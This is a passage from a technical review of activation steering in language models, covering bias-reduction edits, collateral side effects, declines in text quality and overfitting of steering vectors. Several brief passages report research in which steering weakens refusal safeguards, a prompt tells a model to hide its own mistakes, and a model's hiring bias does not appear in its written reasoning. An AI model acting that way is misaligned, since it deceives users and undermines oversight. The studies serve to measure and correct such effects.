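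Li, Song and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. The change in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the improvement in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model, category and settings. Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, kept answering about as often as before, and its unambiguous scores fell in all six categories tested, by as much as 0.381 in one. A fall that large could have taken the score past zero to a bias in the opposite direction.

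A prompt did better than the vector on Qwen's answers about age. Among the questions the model still answered, the share of stereotyped answers was 51.5% without steering, 46.1% with a one-line prompt and 55.2% with the vector. A random direction of equal size left it at 51.5%. This fits the results of *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compared 23 methods and found that no activation steering method beat prompting on the overall balance between effect and side effects.

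The problem may be how researchers build the vector. Li, Song and colleagues also used gradients to build one that widens the gap between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options while leaving the score for "unknown" unchanged, to a first approximation. The ordinary vector was almost perpendicular to this one, with an average cosine of −0.016. On new questions, the ordinary vector made Qwen choose "unknown" 7.0 points more often and lowered its accuracy on unambiguous questions from 48.3% to 45.8%. The gradient-based vector made it choose "unknown" 0.5 points less often and raised accuracy to 49.3%.

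However, it reduced the preference for stereotypes by only 1.6 points, and it worked less well than the ordinary vector in Llama. Other gradient-based directions without the condition on "unknown" did about as well in Qwen, so that condition doesn't explain the gain.

Safety training raises the same concern about declining to answer. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly makes them abstain. *Silenced Biases* therefore uses steering to make models refuse less often and so reveal the unfair preferences that refusals hide.

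### Neutralising gender and race

A different approach is to remove the information about a person's group instead of pushing the model away from stereotypes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this with a gender direction in eight open models. They asked each model which gender a sentence indicated and computed

s = probability of female words − probability of male words

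They then averaged the hidden states for sentences with a clearly positive s, giving more weight to those with a larger s, and measured the result from the average for neutral sentences. They did the same for sentences with a clearly negative s. The steering vector is the difference between these two averages after scaling each to length 1. The edit is

h′ = h + λ(h·v)v

With λ = −1, this is projection, so strongly gendered inputs change the most and neutral ones hardly at all.

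The bias score was the root mean square of s, a measure of its typical size. It fell from 0.49–0.65 before the edit to 0.02–0.37 after it. The weighted vector gave a lower score than an ordinary difference of means in six models, the same score in one and a slightly higher score in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary vector lowered the score only from 0.65 to 0.60, while the weighted one lowered it to 0.32.

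But zero is the wrong target for many of these sentences. The researchers replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset, so many of the remaining sentences still specified the person's gender. A model that scores close to zero on all of them can't output the gender stated in its input. The experiment therefore shows that the edit controls gender information, but not that it removes only stereotypes.

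Cyberey and colleagues also tested the edit on pronouns in sentences about occupations. In Qwen-1.8B, a very small model, most of these sentences had readings above zero, even when the model favoured "he", so projection corrected the male-biased sentences too little. A stronger edit didn't help. The edit worked better after the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of a third of the test examples, which moved the zero point closer to neutral, so a user would need sample data for each new task. With the same adjustment, the edit also narrowed most of the largest gaps between the jobs the model assigned to people with male and female names. The method treats gender as a single scale from male to female, so it doesn't cover non-binary people. It could also miss bias against people who belong to more than one group, such as older women.

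Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built the choice of a neutral point into the edit itself. They averaged the readings for two groups, such as Black and white people, and took the midpoint b:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here u is the direction that separates the groups, scaled to length 1. If the groups' average readings are 4 and 6, this edit sets every reading to 5, while projection would set every reading to 0, far from either group. Setting the readings to 0 left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

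Researchers tested the edit on hiring decisions, where the model had to say whether to interview a candidate. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept bias very low. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12%. This happened in both open models and leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and it did not show in the models' written reasoning.

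In the open models, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. It also reduced bias when the résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1–3.7% in Gemma-3 models. Where the models had been unbiased, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%, so it didn't achieve equality there by rejecting or accepting everyone.

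This is some of the strongest evidence that steering can reduce bias. The model has to answer yes or no, so it can't improve its score by saying "cannot tell". The directions came from short synthetic scenarios, but the tests used real résumés. Moving readings to a midpoint works whichever group the model favours, whereas an edit against familiar stereotypes might have increased this bias.

Models can also be biased against a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models, given text in that dialect, continue in it or switch to standard American English. Steering reduced a probability-based measure of this bias by 7–21%, compared with 3–10% for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Prompting was less effective than steering on every measure. Even after steering, the models matched the dialect only 50–66% of the time.

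Most of this evidence comes from open models released in 2023 or 2024, and even the 2026 tests in *Beyond Bias Scores* used models with at most 7 billion parameters. It's unclear how well these edits would work in today's strongest models.

### When group membership should affect the answer

Removing information about a group is reasonable when that information should make no difference, as in most hiring. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where it should make a difference. American law subjects men but not women to the military draft. A synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not a baseball cap. In an asylum case, the risk of persecution can depend on the applicant's religion.

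Editing a model's representation of gender so that it stops assuming a nurse is a woman could also make it give the wrong answer about who is subject to the military draft. Most bias tests would not reveal this error, because they treat any difference between groups as a fault. Wang and colleagues found that 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed do this.

Their own test has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where the groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they don't. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 that the model gets right. A second measure is whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. A model that always treats groups alike would answer all of the second 1,000 correctly but score zero on difference awareness. Half of the parts concern facts, such as law and employment statistics. The others depend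 on values, such as which groups should get help entering an occupation, so people can reasonably dispute the "right" answers.

Wang and colleagues found that existing ways of reducing bias can make models do worse on this test. For example, prompting a model to correct its own biases could make it ignore real differences, even on factual questions. None of the steering studies above measured difference awareness, so we don't know whether steering has the same effect. The risk seems greatest for edits that remove a gender or race direction from every input. A gate could reduce this risk, but FairSteer's classifier learned to recognise stereotyped answers, not whether a person's group is relevant.

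Models may already have the knowledge that such a gate would need. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that they often default to treating everyone the same because it is simpler than working out which differences matter. Asking them to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results significantly across four benchmarks and ten models. An edit that removed group information would leave the model little information for identifying those differences.

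## What does steering cost the rest of the model?

Steering can also change abilities and behaviours unrelated to its target, because the directions for different concepts overlap and later layers use each hidden state for many purposes.

### Why side effects arise

If v and w are directions of length 1, adding αv to a hidden state changes its reading on w by

α(v·w)

In the earlier toy example, h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Let w = (1, 0) represent something the model should keep. Then v·w is 0.6, so an edit with α = −2, meant to lower the reading on v, also lowers the reading on w by 1.2, from 3 to 1.8. Projection lowers it further, to 1.44. Only readings on directions perpendicular to v stay the same.

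*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to sparse autoencoder features. Steering one feature also shifts its neighbours, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between their directions. Steering a feature in a crowded region therefore shifts many others.

Steering's effect on behaviour also depends on later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature as α(g·v), where g is that feature's gradient. Two concepts with perpendicular directions at the edited layer can therefore still interfere if later layers combine them.

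The approximation only holds for small edits. The side effects of larger ones may not simply add up, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They chose three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, which respond to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. The model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre when any one of these was suppressed, but when all three were suppressed at the same strength, it wrote recipes and instructions with placeholders where the content should be.

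The combined edit was larger, but its size doesn't fully explain the damage. Random directions that distorted the hidden state by the same amount produced placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 outputs, while editing the three features together produced it in 7 of 72. Removing a model's gender, race and age directions together could therefore eliminate abilities that removing any one of them would leave intact.

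### Choosing the least damaging edit

Adding a multiple of v is only one way to reach a given reading on v. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that changes other readings least. They first scale the hidden state h and the direction v to length 1. If the edit replaces h with x, the reading on any other direction f changes by f·(x − h). The average squared change is the damage they want to minimise:

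damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ = average of ffᵀ

Nobody can list every concept in a model, so they estimate Σ from hidden states, as the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. This makes it costly to move along directions in which hidden states usually have large entries. For a target reading t, the problem is then

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and v·x = t

and the solution has the form

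x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − (μ/2)v)

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ and μ are numbers chosen to satisfy the two conditions. If Σ is a multiple of I, the solution is a rotation of h towards v, known as Slerp.

In two dimensions, the two conditions leave at most two possible points, so there is almost nothing to optimise. Dropping the condition on length sets λ to zero and gives a simpler formula:

x = h + (t − h·v)/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) × Σ⁻¹v

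Suppose hidden states have a mean square of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, and we want to lower the reading on v from 2.6 to 0.6. The table compares this solution with adding −2v.

| Edit | New hidden state | Reading on v | Reading on w | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Addition, α = −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 15.5 |
| Least damage | (2.80, −1.35) | 0.6 | 2.80 | 5.9 |

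Both edits reach the target, but the second does 62% less damage by this measure. It barely changes the first entry and moves the second entry further. However, it is longer than plain addition (2.36 against 2), and it would be the worse choice if the second entry held something important.

An edit that reaches the target reading may not change behaviour as intended. The direction Σ⁻¹v in this formula closely resembles the linear probes that steered truthfulness much less than the difference of means did in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. An edit that avoids the directions in which activations vary most may also avoid the ones that later layers use to produce the behaviour.

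Nguyen and colleagues call their method COAST. In practice, it starts from the Slerp rotation and takes a single step towards the solution. This slows text generation by 1–4% compared with no steering. They tested COAST on four models by steering whether the models refused requests, so the results don't directly concern hallucination, recitation or bias. At the same rate of steering success, the models' accuracy on six short benchmarks was up to 20 percentage points higher with COAST than with plain addition.

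Most of this gain seems to come from the rotation rather than the weighting by Σ, because COAST and Slerp performed almost equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, COAST had an average steering success of 52.1% and an accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 51.7% and 66.0% for Slerp. COAST's largest improvement over Slerp was in Llama-3.2-3B, where success rose from 52.7% to 54.8% and accuracy from 60.1% to 60.4%. Both methods set the target in proportion to the hidden state's existing reading, so they barely changed states with little of the property. Plain addition didn't make this adjustment, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

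In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage score and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This doesn't show that Σ gives the right weights, because the comparison included edits of many strengths, and stronger edits both lower accuracy and increase almost any measure of change.

### Effects across many behaviours

A benchmark of general knowledge can miss changes in how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, therefore tested steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including hallucination, bias, reasoning, social behaviour and moral judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with separate edits to reduce refusals, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They then computed two scores:

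effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), over the target tests

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²), over all other tests

Effectiveness measures what share of the gap to a perfect score the edit closes. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. Entanglement measures the typical size of the changes the edit causes elsewhere, counting improvements as well as losses.

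The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement. A negative number means that the target behaviour got worse.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM: project out the difference of means | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| ACE: move the reading to a typical value instead of zero | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
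| CAA: add a difference of means from multiple-choice pairs | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA: add the first principal component | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| LAT: add principal components across several layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

Four of the five methods made hallucination worse in Gemma. PCA in Llama gave the best result for hallucination and also improved some social behaviours. No method was best for all the models.

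The ratios for bias look much better, partly because of the formula. The models already scored well on bias, so a small gain closes a large share of the remaining gap. For example, if accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, effectiveness is 10%, and entanglement of 2% gives a ratio of 5. No successful bias edit closed as much as 20% of the gap.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviour and in moral and political judgement, where entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other models. Social behaviour includes sycophancy, preference for particular brands, claims to have human-like traits and attempts to prolong a conversation. In the worst case, performance on one of these tests fell by 76%. A study that uses only exam questions as control tests would therefore check only the area where side effects are smallest.

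Edits meant to reduce hallucination also shifted the models' political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Edits meant to reduce bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. Two methods with the same aim, PCA and CAA, could also have opposite side effects. In Llama, both reduced claims that went beyond the supplied text and the training data, but PCA reduced contradictions of the supplied text while CAA increased them.

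Siu and colleagues suggest that the differences between methods may come from superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, but they did not test this. They list other possible reasons too.

To limit side effects, they rejected by default any edit that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, edits for refusal and hallucination were more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a gate that applied the edit only to relevant prompts usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and entanglement. For hallucination, gated edits were typically the most effective and added little entanglement.

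The gate worked poorly for bias because questions about bias looked too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. It also failed to protect Llama in one hallucination test, where the edit made the model much more likely to agree with toxic statements about social groups. A gated edit can still have side effects when the gate opens.

### Unchanged exam scores, changed behaviour

Side effects may be hardest to notice when they affect behaviours closely related to the target behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) say an edit should preserve three things: general abilities, closely related behaviours, and those related behaviours when the input becomes misleading.

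Researchers steered four models to rely more on a supplied passage when it contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, if a passage names the Duke Blue Devils as the 1994 college basketball champions, the steered model should give that answer, although the Arkansas Razorbacks won. The model should still use what it learned in training when it has no passage or an irrelevant one, such as a passage about the 1996 champions.

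The table shows accuracy before and after adding a difference-of-means vector.

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The edit worked as intended on contradictory passages and made little difference when there was no passage. But the models became much worse at ignoring irrelevant passages, losing 10–25 percentage points with all five methods in the study. With 500 questions per test, these losses are too large to be due to chance, but most of the small changes without a passage could be.

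MMLU would not have revealed the problem. Across the 20 combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell by more than 5 points only twice, both times with a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more probable. The larger fall was from 55% to 28%, in Llama-3.1-8B. Some damage to fluency did not show up in MMLU scores either. Another trained vector raised Qwen's perplexity from about 4 to 15, while the model's MMLU score rose by a point.

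The contrast set probably explains why irrelevant passages caused such a problem. In every example with a passage, the passage contained the desired answer, so the vector may have encoded copying from the passage regardless of its relevance. Goyal and Daumé had added examples without a passage to protect the model's memory, but these could not teach the model to reject irrelevant ones. Including irrelevant passages in the contrast set might help, though it could also weaken the intended effect.

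Another method tries to protect related behaviour by removing the overlap from the steering vector. In the toy example, subtracting the component of v along w gives

v − (v·w)w = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

An edit along this new vector leaves the reading on w at exactly 3. In the experiment, a version of this method preserved answers about as well as the others when no passage was given. But it still lost 10–22 points when given irrelevant passages, so the protection didn't extend to misleading conditions.

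The same study steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models still refused most openly harmful requests, but their safeguards became easier to bypass.

### What happens to the text

Most of these tests use short answers, which can hide a decline in writing quality. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The steering targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5. Each vector was the average difference in hidden states between 100 pairs of texts, so a strength of 1 moves a hidden state by that difference.

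Stronger edits gave more control. On news articles, the average sentiment of summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was −0.08 without steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. But beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models. Edits that strong move hidden states by more than twice the difference between typical positive and negative examples, so the later layers probably receive states outside their normal range.

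The decline had two stages. At first, the output contained made-up facts that suited the edit. For example, edits that made the sentiment more positive added happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. Made-up facts were more common with edits to sentiment than with edits to reading level, presumably because a change of tone often requires different content. An edit intended to make a model kinder or less biased could therefore increase hallucination while the text still reads well.

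Larger models tolerated strong edits better, and tolerance also depended on the property being steered. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summary quality stayed steady up to a strength of about 1.5 for sentiment but dropped markedly above 1 for toxicity. The models' safety training discourages toxic text, and strong edits often produced loops of toxic words instead of coherent toxic summaries. Steering Anthropic's features outside a safe range also made MMLU scores fall steeply. Edits that suppressed recitation often raised perplexity.

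Most edits did not affect the other properties that Braun and colleagues measured. The exception was steering toxicity, which made summaries by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more negative, whereas steering sentiment barely changed their toxicity. Overlap between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry alone, because v·w equals w·v. The difference must come partly from how later layers use the two directions, or from the texts themselves, since toxic writing is usually negative but most negative writing isn't toxic.

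A gate reduced the damage here too, by skipping the edit at any token where the hidden state had already moved past the average positive example. This improved the summaries but weakened the edit's effect on the target property. Adding a prompt with the same aim also limited the damage, because it allowed a weaker edit. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, an edit strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one.

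Researchers may also underestimate how much text quality declines. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that some outputs passed common checks for loops and abnormal length even though their word variety had dropped to a third of the normal level. Such text may repeat phrases with small changes, which a search for exact loops would miss. Perplexity under the unsteered model was also unreliable. They therefore recommend measuring word variety separately for each prompt, since a recipe naturally uses a narrower vocabulary than an essay.

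### Can researchers predict side effects before steering?

Testing every possible edit on dozens of behaviours takes a lot of compute. Duan tried to predict which sparse autoencoder features would have the fewest side effects, using only measurements taken before steering. These included how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores.

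Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual counts, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It also compares the new features that had the best and worst predictions. The last two columns divide the number of changed features by the size of the change in the model's output scores, so that a feature doesn't look clean just because it has no effect.

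| Model | Rank correlation | Side effects, best predictions | Side effects, worst predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

For the same change in output, the Llama features with the best predictions had 26% fewer side effects than those with the worst. The difference was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, while in Pythia it could easily be chance. The advantage over choosing features at random is probably smaller, and each group contained only 25 to 32 features.

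The most useful measurement depended on the model. In GPT-2 it was how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, as the overlap rule would suggest, while in Pythia and Llama it was the direct effect on output scores. The predictions stayed accurate when Llama's sparse autoencoder was replaced with one that had four times as many features, but using them to choose features no longer reliably reduced side effects. Researchers would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and sparse autoencoder.

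Edits that need less strength may have more side effects. Khan and colleagues measured the smallest strength at which steering a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in more crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and up to −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to neighbouring features with a similar role, which also move and add to the effect. But neighbours with a different role would move too, which would be a side effect.

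In GPT-2, steering crowded features disturbed more of the later features, but Duan steered every feature at the same strength. If a crowded feature needs only half the strength for the desired effect, steering it might do no more harm overall than steering a less crowded one. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so we can't tell from these two studies which kind of feature is better to steer. Neither Duan nor Khan and colleagues predicted changes in behaviour, such as more sycophancy or a shift in political views. Researchers can use these methods to narrow down the candidates, but they still have to test the steered model on the behaviours they want to protect.

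## Does the effect hold beyond the examples it was built from?

A steering vector is usually built from a few dozen to a few thousand examples, but it has to work on new text. It overfits if its effect depends on features of those examples that are unrelated to the target, such as their wording or topic. Researchers can also overfit by choosing the layer and strength that happen to suit one test, or by developing a method on one model and assuming that it works on others.

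### Wording

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's behaviour or personality, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They built the vectors from multiple-choice questions, so a vector could have encoded the answer's letter instead of the behaviour. To prevent this, they randomised whether A or B was the target answer. This kept the letter out of the vector, but the model still responded to the vector differently depending on which letter was the target. On a dataset about accepting correction, the vector worked better when the target was B, and on one about self-awareness it worked better when the target was A.

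In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the same examples but formatted the contrast set in seven ways, with or without an instruction, five worked examples and a ready-filled answer. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average all seven formats moved Llama-2-7B-Chat in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. Vectors that are almost perpendicular can therefore have similar effects, so a low cosine similarity between two papers' truthfulness vectors doesn't show that the vectors do different things.

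The effect can also depend on how the prompt is written. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength on separate calibration questions, then kept it fixed while they changed the prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a difference-of-means vector for hallucination raised the control score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.72 with a different template and to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role. Adding the role therefore removed more than half of the gain, assuming it left the unsteered score at 0.59. In three other models, these changes moved the score by at most 0.05.

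Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts and found that vectors which worked on the original prompts mostly still worked. The rank correlation between the vectors' effects with and without the instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not normally show.

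### Examples that move the wrong way

A vector can also fail on examples just like those it was built from. For each test question, Tan and colleagues measured how steering strength changed the gap between the target answer's score and the other answer's score. In several datasets, steering shifted the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions, even where the average effect looked acceptable.

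Braun and colleagues later found the same problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across 36 datasets, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Some of these shifts may be too small to change the model's answer, so the share of answers that steering makes worse is probably lower.

Averaging can produce a steering vector that moves some examples the wrong way. Suppose a contrast set has three pairs, with differences (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0.33). Its dot product with the third difference is −0.67, so adding it moves examples like the third one backwards. This failure may not show up in the average score, because the vector works for most examples.

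Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets where the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups overlapped less along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that models don't represent along a single line. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and an old model, but the averaging problem does not depend on the model's age.

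### Topic

The clearest case of a vector tied to its topic comes from truthfulness. Ying and colleagues tested steering on factual questions with a direction built from sycophantic lies, and it did more harm than the general truth direction, which did slight harm in the same test. A vector meant to stop a model from flattering its users could therefore make it less accurate about facts.

Training a model further can make a direction generalise less well. In the base version of Llama's 70B model, probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. In the chat version, the score was 0.62.

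Some failures across topics come from the choice of layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* separates a direction that tracks truth from one whose meaning flips when a sentence contains "not". In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the stable one about 10%. By layer 12 they explained equal shares, and in the middle layers the stable direction explained more. Truth also became readable at later layers for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, so the best layer for one task can be poor for another.

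Researchers can partly predict how well a probe will transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer in Ying and colleagues' tests. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the hidden states on the new topic explained 98%:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose the probes are a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5), and the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes seem to point in very different directions. The weighted similarity is 0.995, because the hidden states hardly vary along the axis on which the probes differ. The weighted similarity predicts whether a probe will classify new examples correctly, but a probe that classifies well may still be poor for steering the model.

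In other studies, the effect did hold on new examples. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) built Inference-Time Intervention vectors from TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to multiple-choice versions of two other benchmarks. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score rose from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. CASAL's training also carried over between sets of trivia questions, and the directions for famous quotations worked on literary openings and vice versa. But in all these cases, the new examples were fairly similar to the old ones. FairSteer's large gains on bias questions with a "cannot tell" option were mostly smaller on other bias tests.

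### The test used to choose the settings

Suppose a researcher tries a vector at 32 layers and 10 strengths, which makes 320 settings, and tests each on the same 100 questions. The unsteered model gets 50% right. Suppose also that steering has no real effect on accuracy and only changes which questions the model gets right. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

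The highest of 320 independent scores is typically about 2.9 standard errors above the average. The best setting would therefore score about 64%, which looks like a gain of 14 points even though the vector does nothing useful.

The true figure is smaller for two reasons. Settings with neighbouring layers or similar strengths give many of the same answers, so 320 settings offer far fewer than 320 independent chances of a lucky score. A steered model also keeps many of its original answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of switching between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain falls from 5 points to 3. The table shows the effect of both, assuming 20 independent settings for illustration.

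| Assumption | Independent settings | Standard error | Expected best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings are independent | 320 | 5 points | 14 points |
| Many settings give similar answers | 20 | 5 points | 9 points |
| Each answer also has only a 10% chance of switching | 20 | 3 points | 6 points |

Even 6 points is as large as some of the gains that steering papers report. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the best setting on a validation set, then reporting its score on separate test questions. A setting that did best only by luck has an expected gain of zero on the test questions. The test score is still noisy, though, and 100 questions are too few to confirm a gain of a few points. The bias also returns if researchers look at the test score, adjust the settings and try again.

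In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered models towards faults such as hallucination and sycophancy to produce training examples for detectors. They tried 320 settings, covering four faults, four methods, two models and 10 strengths. They compared these settings on 100 validation prompts per fault and kept the official test data for the final comparison of detectors. Steering produced better detectors than prompting for three of the four faults, but only 41 of the 136 steering configurations they tested this way beat prompting. Reporting only the best configuration for each fault would have made steering look much more dependable.

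*Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose each method's steering strength on the same English prompts it used for evaluation, and acknowledges that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. Any overestimate is probably small, because the paper chose one strength per method for a large set of concepts instead of tuning it for each concept.

### Conversations, long answers and other languages

Tuning a method on a validation set reduces the risk that its results are due to luck, but the method can still fail when conditions change. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tuned several methods by cross-validation on the first reply of a conversation, then continued for 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. The targets were five general concepts, not truthfulness or bias. With a difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept fluently fell from 36% at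 the first turn to 10% by the end. This happened because the model began repeating itself, so the strength that suited a single reply was wrong for a long conversation. The share fell from 52% to 37% for the best rival steering method and from 91% to 71% for a system prompt. The paper's method, which uses a subspace instead of a single direction, overtook the system prompt by turn 20.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that steering can keep a model honest over several turns of conversation. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes, and a simulated user asked about them over five turns. Three kinds of steering kept the model about as honest as it was with an honest prompt. In a similar 10-turn test of compassion, the replies became less coherent with a fixed vector but not with two edits whose size depended on the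 token. The fixed vector also caused the most repetition in both tests.

Gates may also have trouble in conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth probes work well on short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie comes earlier. A gate that uses the activations at the latest token could therefore miss a false statement from an earlier turn.

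Deshpande and colleagues generated answers of 256 tokens, while most of the earlier studies they cite stopped at 128 or fewer. At this longer length, stronger steering consistently made the answers less varied. Scoring each answer separately wouldn't reveal if a steered model gave nearly the same answer to many different questions.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested whether steering transfers from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors represented general concepts. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The table shows changes from unsteered Gemma-2-2B in the same language. A-PSR learns its directions and varies the steering strength by token, while FLAS uses a trained network to compute the edit from a description of the concept.

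| Method | Concept gain: English | Other languages | Relevance lost: English | Other languages | Fluency lost: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The difference of means had the same effect on the concept in the other languages as in English, but it did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency. The transfer would have looked perfect if only the target behaviour had been measured. FLAS lost more than half of its effect. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, 11 harmed relevance more outside English than in English, and nine harmed fluency more.

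### Other models

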